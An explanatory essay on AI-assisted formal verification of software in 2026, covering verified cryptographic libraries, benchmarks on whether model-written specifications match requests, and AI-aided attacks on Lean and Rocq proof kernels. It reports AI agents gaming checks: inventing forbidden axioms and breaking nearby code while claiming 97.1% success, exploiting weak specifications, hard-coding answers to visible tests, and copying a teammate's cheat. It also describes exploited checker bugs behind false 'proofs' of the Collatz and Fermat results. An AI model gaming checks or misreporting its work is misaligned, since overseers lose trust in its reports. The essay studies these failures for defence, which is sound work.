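Cryptographic code has attracted the most work, because mistakes in it are dangerous and published standards define what it should compute. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated Rust code used in blockchain systems into Lean. In February, the AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about the range of a function's results, but people still had to find the loop invariants.

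By September, agents were writing proofs too. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Part of the code is already in SymCrypt and part is experimental. The Lean files contain 237,000 lines, and agents wrote nearly all the proofs. Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took about six months. Later, an agent specified, wrote and verified a whole new algorithm in about a week, and people reviewed it in a few days.

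The work exposed real bugs. In code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, one function compares two lists of numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines all the differences into one number between 0 and 65,535, which is 0 only for equal lists, then subtracts 1 and discards the lowest 8 binary digits when it should discard 16. If the combined difference is 65,535, subtracting 1 gives 65,534, and discarding 8 digits leaves 255, so the function reports that two different lists are equal. The function could not be proved to meet its one-line specification until someone changed the 8 to 16.

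### The "Signal" result

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified curve25519-dalek, a library of elliptic-curve arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses. A report by Inc. Russia on this research describes an AI tool that verified Signal's protocol itself in half a day for less than $500, a task that had taken three people five months. But a proof about the library doesn't show that the protocol keeps messages secret.

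Claude Fable 5 wrote the library's proofs and intermediate specifications in 11.4 hours for $466.99. People had supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, a collection of mathematical facts including 48 axioms, and the order in which to tackle the parts. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing the 11.4 hours with the original project's five months, which is calendar time, not hours worked.

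Their earlier attempt cost $1,452, and the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of what was required. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, including one that unconditionally declared any string of bytes to be the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken neighbouring parts of the library. The agent's instructions forbade both practices, but software enforced only the rule against changing the specification being proved, and that rule held throughout. Given a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had been able to do the work without inventing axioms.

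### Keeping out empty proofs

Proof languages let authors mark a gap in a proof and return to it later, using `sorry` in Lean or `assume(false)` in Verus. A model can get a passing result without proving the original specification by leaving such a marker in, adding a convenient axiom or changing the specification to `ensures true`, which any program satisfies.

Software can block all of these. Ye and colleagues start with a fresh version of the project, copy in only the parts an agent may edit, and reject any proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved list. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem to match the original byte for byte. Sun and colleagues also recheck every edited file, so that a proof can't pass by breaking the code around it.

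Such a filter doesn't help when a program meets a specification that is too weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its program. The share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its answers, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

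Zhao and colleagues add a language model that judges whether the program uses the requested algorithm. This lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%, partly because Gemini had written simpler, slower algorithms that met the specification. The judge is useful for a benchmark, but its verdicts lack the certainty of a proof. Ye and colleagues instead accept a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference program is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors their own reviewers had missed, but they can't reveal a specification that is too weak.

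### The price of proof, and what the tasks leave out

Cost was historically the main obstacle to verifying software. According to Paraskevopoulou's post, CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years, and seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 20. Tan cites 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code as typical. SymCrypt has about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust, but the length matters less when agents write the Lean. Ho and colleagues estimate a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust, which would bring the total to tens of thousands of dollars. On seven of their hardest proofs, Claude Opus 5 cost 2.5 times less than Opus 4.8, an earlier version. Serbanuta and colleagues cut the recorded cost of proving all of VeriContest from $1,792 to $643 by trying a cheap model first on every theorem.

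These figures cover payments for the models but not the salaries of the people who built the tools and reviewed the theorems. Sun and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether anyone can maintain the generated proofs as the code changes.

However, people now have to read much less. In SymCrypt, they have to review the main theorems and about 2,800 lines of Lean that restate the standards and describe special processor instructions, but not the 125,000 lines of proof steps. Intermediate specifications also need little trust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes agents verifying a small operating system in Rocq, explains that Rocq rejects the theorem about the whole system if the specifications of two parts don't fit together.

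The theorems do not cover several things that matter in practice. SymCrypt's proofs do not rule out an attacker learning a key by timing the program, so its engineers test for that separately. The translator that Ho and colleagues use can't handle concurrent programs, which do several things at once and are the kind that failed in the Therac-25. Benchmarks have only begun to include such programs, as in *VerusWeave* (2026), which is about repairing their proofs.

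The largest omission in these benchmarks is that nearly all of them supply the specification instead of requiring the model to write it. Ho and colleagues could copy theirs almost line by line from a published standard, but a shop has no such standard for its refunds. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for testing single stages instead of the whole path from a request to a verified program. VeriContest does test the whole path. Working only from the problem descriptions, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48% of the problems, but its specification, program and proof all passed for only 5.3%.

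## Tests of whether the specification says what was meant

Most software, unlike SymCrypt, has no published standard to copy a specification from, so somebody has to write the specification from a few sentences of ordinary language. Language models increasingly do this too. The verifier has no access to the user's request, so a proof can't show that the specification matches what the user wanted.

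### Sorting, one clause at a time

McConnell and colleagues' sorting specification required only that the output be in order, so it accepted a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that an empty list also passes, because nothing in it is out of order.

The missing requirement, that the output contain the same items as the input, takes several attempts to write precisely. The table adds one requirement at a time and shows what a program could still return for the list 5, 2, 2.

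| Requirement on the output | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The items are in order | an empty list |
| Also, every item in the output is in the input | an empty list |
| Also, every item in the input is in the output | 2, 5 |
| Also, each item appears as often as in the input | none |

With all four requirements, only 2, 2, 5 passes. The specification now fully determines the answer for lists of whole numbers, but it leaves open other things the user may care about. Suppose the shop sorts refund requests by date. Two requests from the same day count as equal, so the program can put them in either order, but staff may expect the one that arrived first to stay first. Programmers call a sort stable if it keeps equal items in their original order, and the specification needs another clause to require this.

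The specification also doesn't limit running time or memory use. A program could try every possible ordering until it found a sorted one. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. Only a frame condition would stop the program from changing other data. Authors sometimes leave such requirements out on purpose. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts its specifications to the relation between input and output, so that the same specification fits any programming language.

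### Too weak, too strong, contradictory or about something else

The sorting specification was too weak, because wrong programs could meet it. A specification is too strong if it rules out correct programs, for example by demanding a stable sort when the user doesn't need one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows how both faults can arise in a one-sentence task: find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if it isn't there.

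A search for the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 should return position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the returned position contain a 20 is too weak, because 3 also passes. A specification that always requires the returned position to contain the number sought is impossible to meet when that number is missing from the list. In a search for 24, for example, it would reject the correct answer, −1.

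By contrast, a stronger condition on the input gives a weaker guarantee. If the specification assumes that the list has no repeated numbers, a program can pass even if it fails on the list above. If no input satisfies the condition, every program passes. For example, if the shop's refund rules apply only to orders that are both under and over 30 days old, a program can pay out any amount and still meet them.

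Contradictory requirements on a program's output are easy to notice because no program passes, but contradictory assumptions about its input can go unnoticed. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand a specification whose assumption excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, to see whether common tests would expose the flaw. The specification still got a perfect score, because it allowed every correct output in the tests and excluded every wrong one.

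A specification can also describe a different task from the one requested. In one of Amster and colleagues' examples, the request is to remove the first item of a list, but the specification describes removing the last. An ordinary, useful program meets that specification, so nothing looks odd until someone compares the specification with the request.

Experts make these mistakes as well. Nair and colleagues examined a published benchmark's reference specification for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h*. Because of a misplaced bracket, the requirement applies only when *a* is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, a program could return 999 instead of 3 and still meet the specification. The specification that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the same task required the correct area.

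### How often models get it right

Researchers can test a specification much as they test a program, by checking that it allows known correct answers and excludes known wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Contestants there try to find inputs that make each other's programs fail, which gave the researchers realistic wrong answers.

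Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. If the tests had not included wrong answers and invalid inputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%.

Agarwal and colleagues also had programs by GPT-5.3-Codex for 187 of the problems whose specifications it got wrong. It had solved 153 of these problems correctly in Python. Like many human programmers, a model can evidently write a correct program without being able to state precisely what makes it correct.

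Yang and colleagues reported much lower scores for specifications written in Rocq for 164 short programming problems. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.0%, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.2%. These figures understate the models' ability, because a specification counted only if a model could also prove that it allowed every known correct answer. The strongest prover could do this for only 30.5% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, so the best model scored almost as high as the experts on this measure.

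Many of the models' failures in Rocq were grammatical. Only 78% of Gemini's specifications and 8% of DeepSeek's were valid Rocq. Every specification that accepted all the correct answers also rejected the wrong ones, so on these simple problems the models had more trouble with the language than with the meaning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones write proof languages far more fluently.

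Scores of this kind generally need careful reading. Nair and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in four set-ups on tasks from the VERINA benchmark and recorded 469 failures on the example tests. In 357 of them, the testing software itself had reported an error.

### Real bug reports

A contest problem describes one function completely, but in a real project a bug report may be vague and the repair may involve several functions. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal specification, a verified repair and a proof for each of 500 reported problems in Python projects. The paper then tests Claude Opus 4.8 on the same problems under different conditions.

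| What Opus 4.8 had to work with | Problems solved, by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | 85.0% |
| The report, a verifier and a specification it wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The report and the location of the fault | 88.2% |
| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. Opus did no better when it wrote its own specification, but it did much better when given a correct one, even allowing for the fact that the specification also shows where the fault is.

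An audit explains the difference. When Opus had to write specifications from the reports, on average only 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was that they correctly described some of the functions the repair had to change but left out others. A proof about the described functions does not cover the omitted ones. Language models carried out the audit by looking for counterexamples, so the figures are estimates.

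Bad specifications were more common when the repair was also bad. In the runs where Opus wrote both, 92% of the specifications failed the audit when the repair was wrong. But 51% failed when the repair passed the tests, so a passing repair is weak evidence of a good specification.

### When the code is wrong already

Companies could also ask a model to write specifications for the large amount of existing code that has none. If the code has a bug, a faithful specification should make verification fail. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the problem description and the program, but not whether the program was correct.

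Each model wrote a specification that matched the description and exposed the bug for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. In 185 cases across the three models, the faulty program passed verification. Wang and colleagues classify the specifications in 74 of these cases as too weak to exclude the bug and the other 111 as misled, meaning that the model had followed the faulty code. In the refund example, a model would make this mistake if it read a program that omits the discount and wrote "the refund is the list price minus postage". The program would then pass verification, and the shop would have a proof that it pays €55.

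GPT-5.5 had the fewest such cases, 33, compared with 83 for GPT-5.4-mini. A failed verification was also uninformative, because most correct programs failed. Even with GPT-5.5's specifications, only 25.2% of the correct programs passed.

One remedy is to let the model revise its specification when verification fails. This raised the share of correct programs that passed from 18.5% to 24.3% across the three models. On faulty programs the results were less consistent, and GPT-5.5 had slightly fewer faithful specifications than before the revisions. A proof can fail because either the program or the specification is wrong, so a model that keeps adjusting the specification until the proof succeeds may write the bug into it. Asking the models to first consider the description by itself made little difference. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current models may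 do better with it on.

### Tests are specifications too

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) places tests at the weak end of a range of specifications. A set of tests specifies the program's output only for the inputs tested. If the shop's only test is that a €60 headset with a 10% discount gives a refund of €49, a program that always returns 49 passes.

Tests require little effort and any programmer can read them, so most coding agents work towards passing them. Ma and colleagues measured how much the hidden tests in their benchmark missed. For each of Opus's repairs that had passed, a model searched for an input on which it behaved differently from the human repair. When they counted only repairs for which the search found no such input, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a vague bug report can allow more than one repair.

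In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents tests that covered each feature of a program separately, and kept back tests that combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for weaker models and larger programs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad, because features that fail to work together may just be badly engineered. Some cases are clearer, such as the agent that was supposed to write a compiler and instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

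Agents also differ in how they respond to a faulty test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking their instructions. Agents using one OpenAI model rarely cheated when working alone, but most did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), every frontier model tested sometimes exploited gaps in its task, and explicit instructions not to do so reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

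Proofs don't remove this tendency. Tan rewarded a model for verified programs, and it learned to write programs that returned a constant when the specification allowed it. In another task, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model just called it.

### Showing examples to the user

Only the user knows what the user meant, so several remedies are designed to make it easier to find out. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. Few users would say which they meant without being asked, but most could pick the right list if shown both.

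The TiCoder system has a model write several candidate programs, then looks for inputs on which they disagree. It shows the user one such input with a proposed output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%, and the developers found the work less tiring. The approved examples remain useful as tests.

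The method finds an ambiguity only if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate omits the discount, they all return €55 and the shop's manager never sees the question. The study was also small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri notes that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

Examples can also expose a weak specification without a user present. A tool takes a correct input and output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. The automatic test found this error and several other specifications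 that the experts had mislabelled. Someone still has to supply trustworthy examples, and the changed outputs have to resemble mistakes that programs really make.

### Translating the specification back

Another remedy is to translate the specification back into ordinary language and compare the translation with the request. The comparison is less reliable if the translator already knows what the specification is supposed to require. A model that has just read "remove the first item" may describe the specification that way even if the specification requires removing the last item.

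Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first receives only the specification and describes it in English. The second, the judge, receives only that description and the original request, and checks whether the two mean the same thing. In the example, the first model writes that the result contains all elements except the last, and the judge flags the conflict with the word "first" in the request.

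The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. The Dafny pairs describe small programs and the others describe competition mathematics. They created mismatches by altering one side of a correct pair. They also rewrote about a third of the formal statements without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing signs of editing. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still pass Dafny's verifier.

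The scores below average two percentages: the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepted and the share of faulty pairs that it flagged.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the two texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

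The judge flagged 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs when the translator could see the request than when it could not.

However, most of claimcheck's gain over the single model with the list comes from fewer false alarms. For Lean, it flagged 88.4% of faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model. A company more worried about approving a bad specification than about rereading a good one might prefer the simpler method for Lean. The gain also depends on the judge, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these results. With the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal statement scored within a point of the single model with the list.

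The faults in this benchmark are also artificial. In Isabelle and Rocq, most are the opposite of the correct statement, which is easy to spot. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements with natural mistakes, where translating back did worse than comparing the texts directly. Their specifications are also all short, so the results don't show whether the method would notice a missing function in a large project, which is the fault Ma and colleagues found most often.

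### A few rules for the whole system

People can also write a few invariants, which are statements that must remain true whatever the program does, instead of reviewing a specification for every function. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant for a module can replace hundreds of function specifications, which makes review manageable.

For the shop, such a rule might be that total refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid for it. The customer paid €54 for the headset, so the rule blocks the mistaken refund of €55 even if the refund specification omits the discount. It would not block a refund of €54, where the program fails to account for the postage. It also would not help a customer who receives nothing, since a shop that never pays refunds obeys the rule. Invariants of this kind limit damage well, but they leave most of what makes the program useful unspecified.

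Partial specifications can still find bugs. Lahiri reports that conditions written by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an older automatic method missed.

### Who decides that a specification is faithful

When a model judges whether a specification matches the request, the claim that the program does what the user asked again depends partly on a model that can be wrong, as well as on the proof checker. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 that were demonstrably wrong. A different model would not be fully independent, because models trained on similar text may misread a request in the same way, and an instruction hidden in the request could mislead both.

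Repeated attempts also weaken a fallible judge, though not a sound checker. For Dafny, claimcheck missed 5.5% of the faulty pairs. If a model submitted ten different wrong specifications, each with an independent 5.5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one was approved would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%.

A model is more trustworthy as a critic than as a judge, because other people can check its objections. If its objection is that the sorting specification allows an empty list as output, a deterministic tool can confirm this, and the user can see that an empty list is wrong. If the model finds no objection, the specification may still be wrong.

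Supporters of formal methods reply that people can make the final decision themselves, because a specification is usually much shorter than the code and its proof. This is true of large projects such as SymCrypt, but the specification for a small program can be about as long as the code, as in the Dafny search shown earlier.

Even short specifications can be hard to read. *STL* (2023) reviews tests of how well people read temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen in a system. The evidence suggests that such specifications are not inherently readable, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how well people understand them. The specification for common elements was only two lines long, but expert reviewers missed that an empty list meets it. Readers probably do better when they see the specification next to a few of the strangest results it allows.

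## Attacks on verified software and on the checkers themselves

Even a proof of the right specification depends on the trusted base, which includes the compiler, the runtime and the checker. Researchers have looked for flaws in this base by attacking verified software. In 2026, AI models began to do much of the searching.

### Where the bugs were before AI

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. In 2011 researchers tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares the results. A compiler that disagrees with all the others is almost certainly wrong. Csmith exposed 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including a few in CompCert.

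One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert generated evaluated it as false because CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned. This bug and five like it were in the front end, an early stage of translation that the proof didn't cover. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof didn't rule this out because CompCert's description of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the instruction, so it never ran.

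CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong translations in the new version. In every other compiler they tested, they found bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages, which had proofs.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, verified systems in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. Code review and testing turned up 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the "shim layer", unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. As Faria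 (2017) pointed out, the paper reports no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the researchers had spent more than eight months looking there.

*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, mentions whether the system carries out a request at most once as a typical question for such a specification. If the specification doesn't settle this, the shop's agent could pay a refund twice.

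### Proofs that nobody ran

A project can also have proofs that its own software never checks. In February 2026 the auditing firm Symbolic Software examined libcrux, a cryptographic library from CE Labs. CE Labs had just written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports two errors in the library's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, and one false statement in a proof.

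One specification error concerns rounding. A step of ML-KEM takes a small whole number *x* and computes 3329*x*/2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number, where *d* is a setting. Computers usually round by adding half the divisor, dividing, and dropping the remainder. For *d* = 1 the divisor is 2, so the specification should have added 1. It added 1,664, which is right for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329, so for *x* = 0 it gave 832 instead of 0.

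The code that users run had the correct formula, so any real attempt to prove that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the project had marked that proof as "admitted", which makes the verifier accept it unchecked. The false statement in the proof, that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single binary digit, went unnoticed because the default settings skipped slow proofs. A status page listed that part of the library as fully verified.

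The two firms were in a public quarrel at the time, and this is one side's account. The account also overstates the rounding error by claiming that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input at five settings. At *d* = 11, the formula and the standard agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0. CE Labs could fairly say that these three errors did not make the running code compute anything wrong, but a user who relied on the status page would have relied on a check that never took place. The designs in the earlier sections avoid this problem by having the recipient run the check.

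### The lean-zip test

By April 2026, ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend. The main method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew had been proved correct.

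Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the code that unpacks ZIP files and the compression code. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib, a widely used C compression library. Special versions of the program checked for memory faults, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved. Attackers can sometimes use such faults to take over a computer.

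In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program. None of the crashes came from a memory fault in lean-zip's own code. The programmer traced the crashes to two bugs.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve space for an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the size requested. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps round to a small number, as the Therac-25's counter wrapped to zero. The runtime then reserves too little space, and the program writes past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was under review when the post appeared.

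The other bug was in the parser, which reads an archive's table of contents. The parser tried to reserve as much memory as the file size listed in the archive, without checking that size, so an absurdly large value crashed the program. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the real size of the archive. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's parser, yet the post at first describes everything the programmer gave Claude, including the archive handling, as purely verified code. A customer could misjudge what the proofs cover in the same way as the person planning the attack.

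Some of the credit the post gives verification for the lack of memory faults belongs to the programming language, because ordinary Lean code can't read or write outside an array the way C code can. The parser had no proofs and still had no memory fault of its own. The proofs specifically show that the output is right, but the tools in this test mostly looked for crashes and memory faults. So the result supports memory-safe languages at least as much as it supports proofs.

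### Faults in the kernels

A fault in the runtime affects programs while they run, whereas a fault in the kernel can affect the proofs themselves. A kernel that accepts a proof of a false statement is unsound, and that one statement is enough to prove anything. For example, if a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 6 and adding 49 gives 49 = 55. The kernel would then also accept a proof that a program that pays €55 pays €49.

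Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because people regularly reported such bugs in Coq, now called Rocq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4's developers kept that kernel but added features, mainly for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

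In March 2026 a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, but none in Lean's official kernel. But on 22 July Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026).

To exploit that bug, an attacker needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. This is possible because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file, and these can even redefine what the word "theorem" does. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking untrusted proofs with comparator, a tool that processes the untrusted files in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which can't run. Comparator then confirms that the proof is valid and proves the statement the user asked for. The bug Hulin found does not get past comparator,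 but the next bug did.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is a famous open problem that takes two lines to state. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. The proof was invalid, and the developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains how it passed both. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda did inspect that part, but an unrelated bug meant it failed to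 compare a name somewhere else. In the part the official kernel ignored, the proof contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept because of its own bug.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long proof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. The developers wrote a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Lean's release notes for the fix (2026) confirm that the exploit worked even through comparator, and advise anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

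Nanoda's bug was already public. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and Bailey's project had repaired it a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had read Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Whatever the explanation, a published repair shows attackers the flaw in every copy that nobody has updated.

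A note with *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post discussed below, explains that Kumar published the proof to promote his company, not to deceive mathematicians. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The note adds that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could find the trick.

Lean's August release notes (2026) list repairs to five soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. The developers also added several checks against faults that nobody had yet shown how to exploit. Later that month, the notes on a trial version (2026) described another change, which makes the kernel reject a class of definitions that its checks could previously miss.

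Users can also weaken the protection by trusting more than the kernel. Lean has an option that accepts the result of running compiled code as part of a proof, which is faster than having the kernel check every step. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting up text that gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition implied. The security firm found the mismatch with GPT-5.6 and used the resulting contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra axiom stating that the compiled result was right. The vericoding benchmarks use filters that allow only approved axioms, and such a filter would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers repaired the dangerous part within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within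 five days.

### Several checkers instead of one

Carneiro lists three ways to keep a kernel sound: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He considers testing the weakest, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never imagined an error. The Pentium's designers missed the gap in the division table for the same reason.

Reimplementing Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, has become popular. Lean's developers (2026) said in June that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The fastest checked Lean's main mathematics library in about one minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the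 official checker, so running it as a second check adds little computing time.

The reason for this is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains in its report on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There is good evidence of this for accidental errors. The Csmith researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a random program, although an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which people wrote separate versions of the same program, found many shared errors.

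Checkers can share faults for several reasons, one of which is copied code. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a separate program in a different language, but it had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its code for handling those definitions was translated from the official code.

Another is that some parts of the logic are hard for everyone. The arena tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs. The official checker and nanoda now reject all of them, but nine entries accept at least one, and six entries from four projects accept the same one. If we count one version from each project, the four accept 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the proofs. If their errors were spread at random, the chance of all four sharing one would be about (2 × 2 × 3 × 4)/97³, or 1 in 19,000. Choosing these four after seeing the results makes the coincidence look less likely than it is, but chance is still a poor explanation.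 The shared failure and the Collatz bug both involve one of the most complicated kinds of definition in Lean.

The third reason applies even if the programmers share nothing. An attacker can look for a different bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits them all, as the Collatz proof did with two checkers.

### Chance errors and directed search

Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one in a million flawed proofs (an invented rate), and the checkers' errors are unrelated. An honest author's mistake then passes all *k* checkers with probability (10⁻⁶)^*k*.

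Now suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable bug in each checker. If these chances are independent, the attacker beats all *k* with probability 0.5^*k*. But the same model does all the searching, and a model that is good at finding bugs in one checker is probably good at finding them in others. Suppose it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance against each checker, or weak, with a 10% chance. Its chance against a single checker is still 50%, but its chance against all *k* is (0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*)/2.

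| Number of checkers | Honest mistake passes all | Attacker beats all, successes unrelated | Attacker beats all, strong or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.1% | 17.4% |

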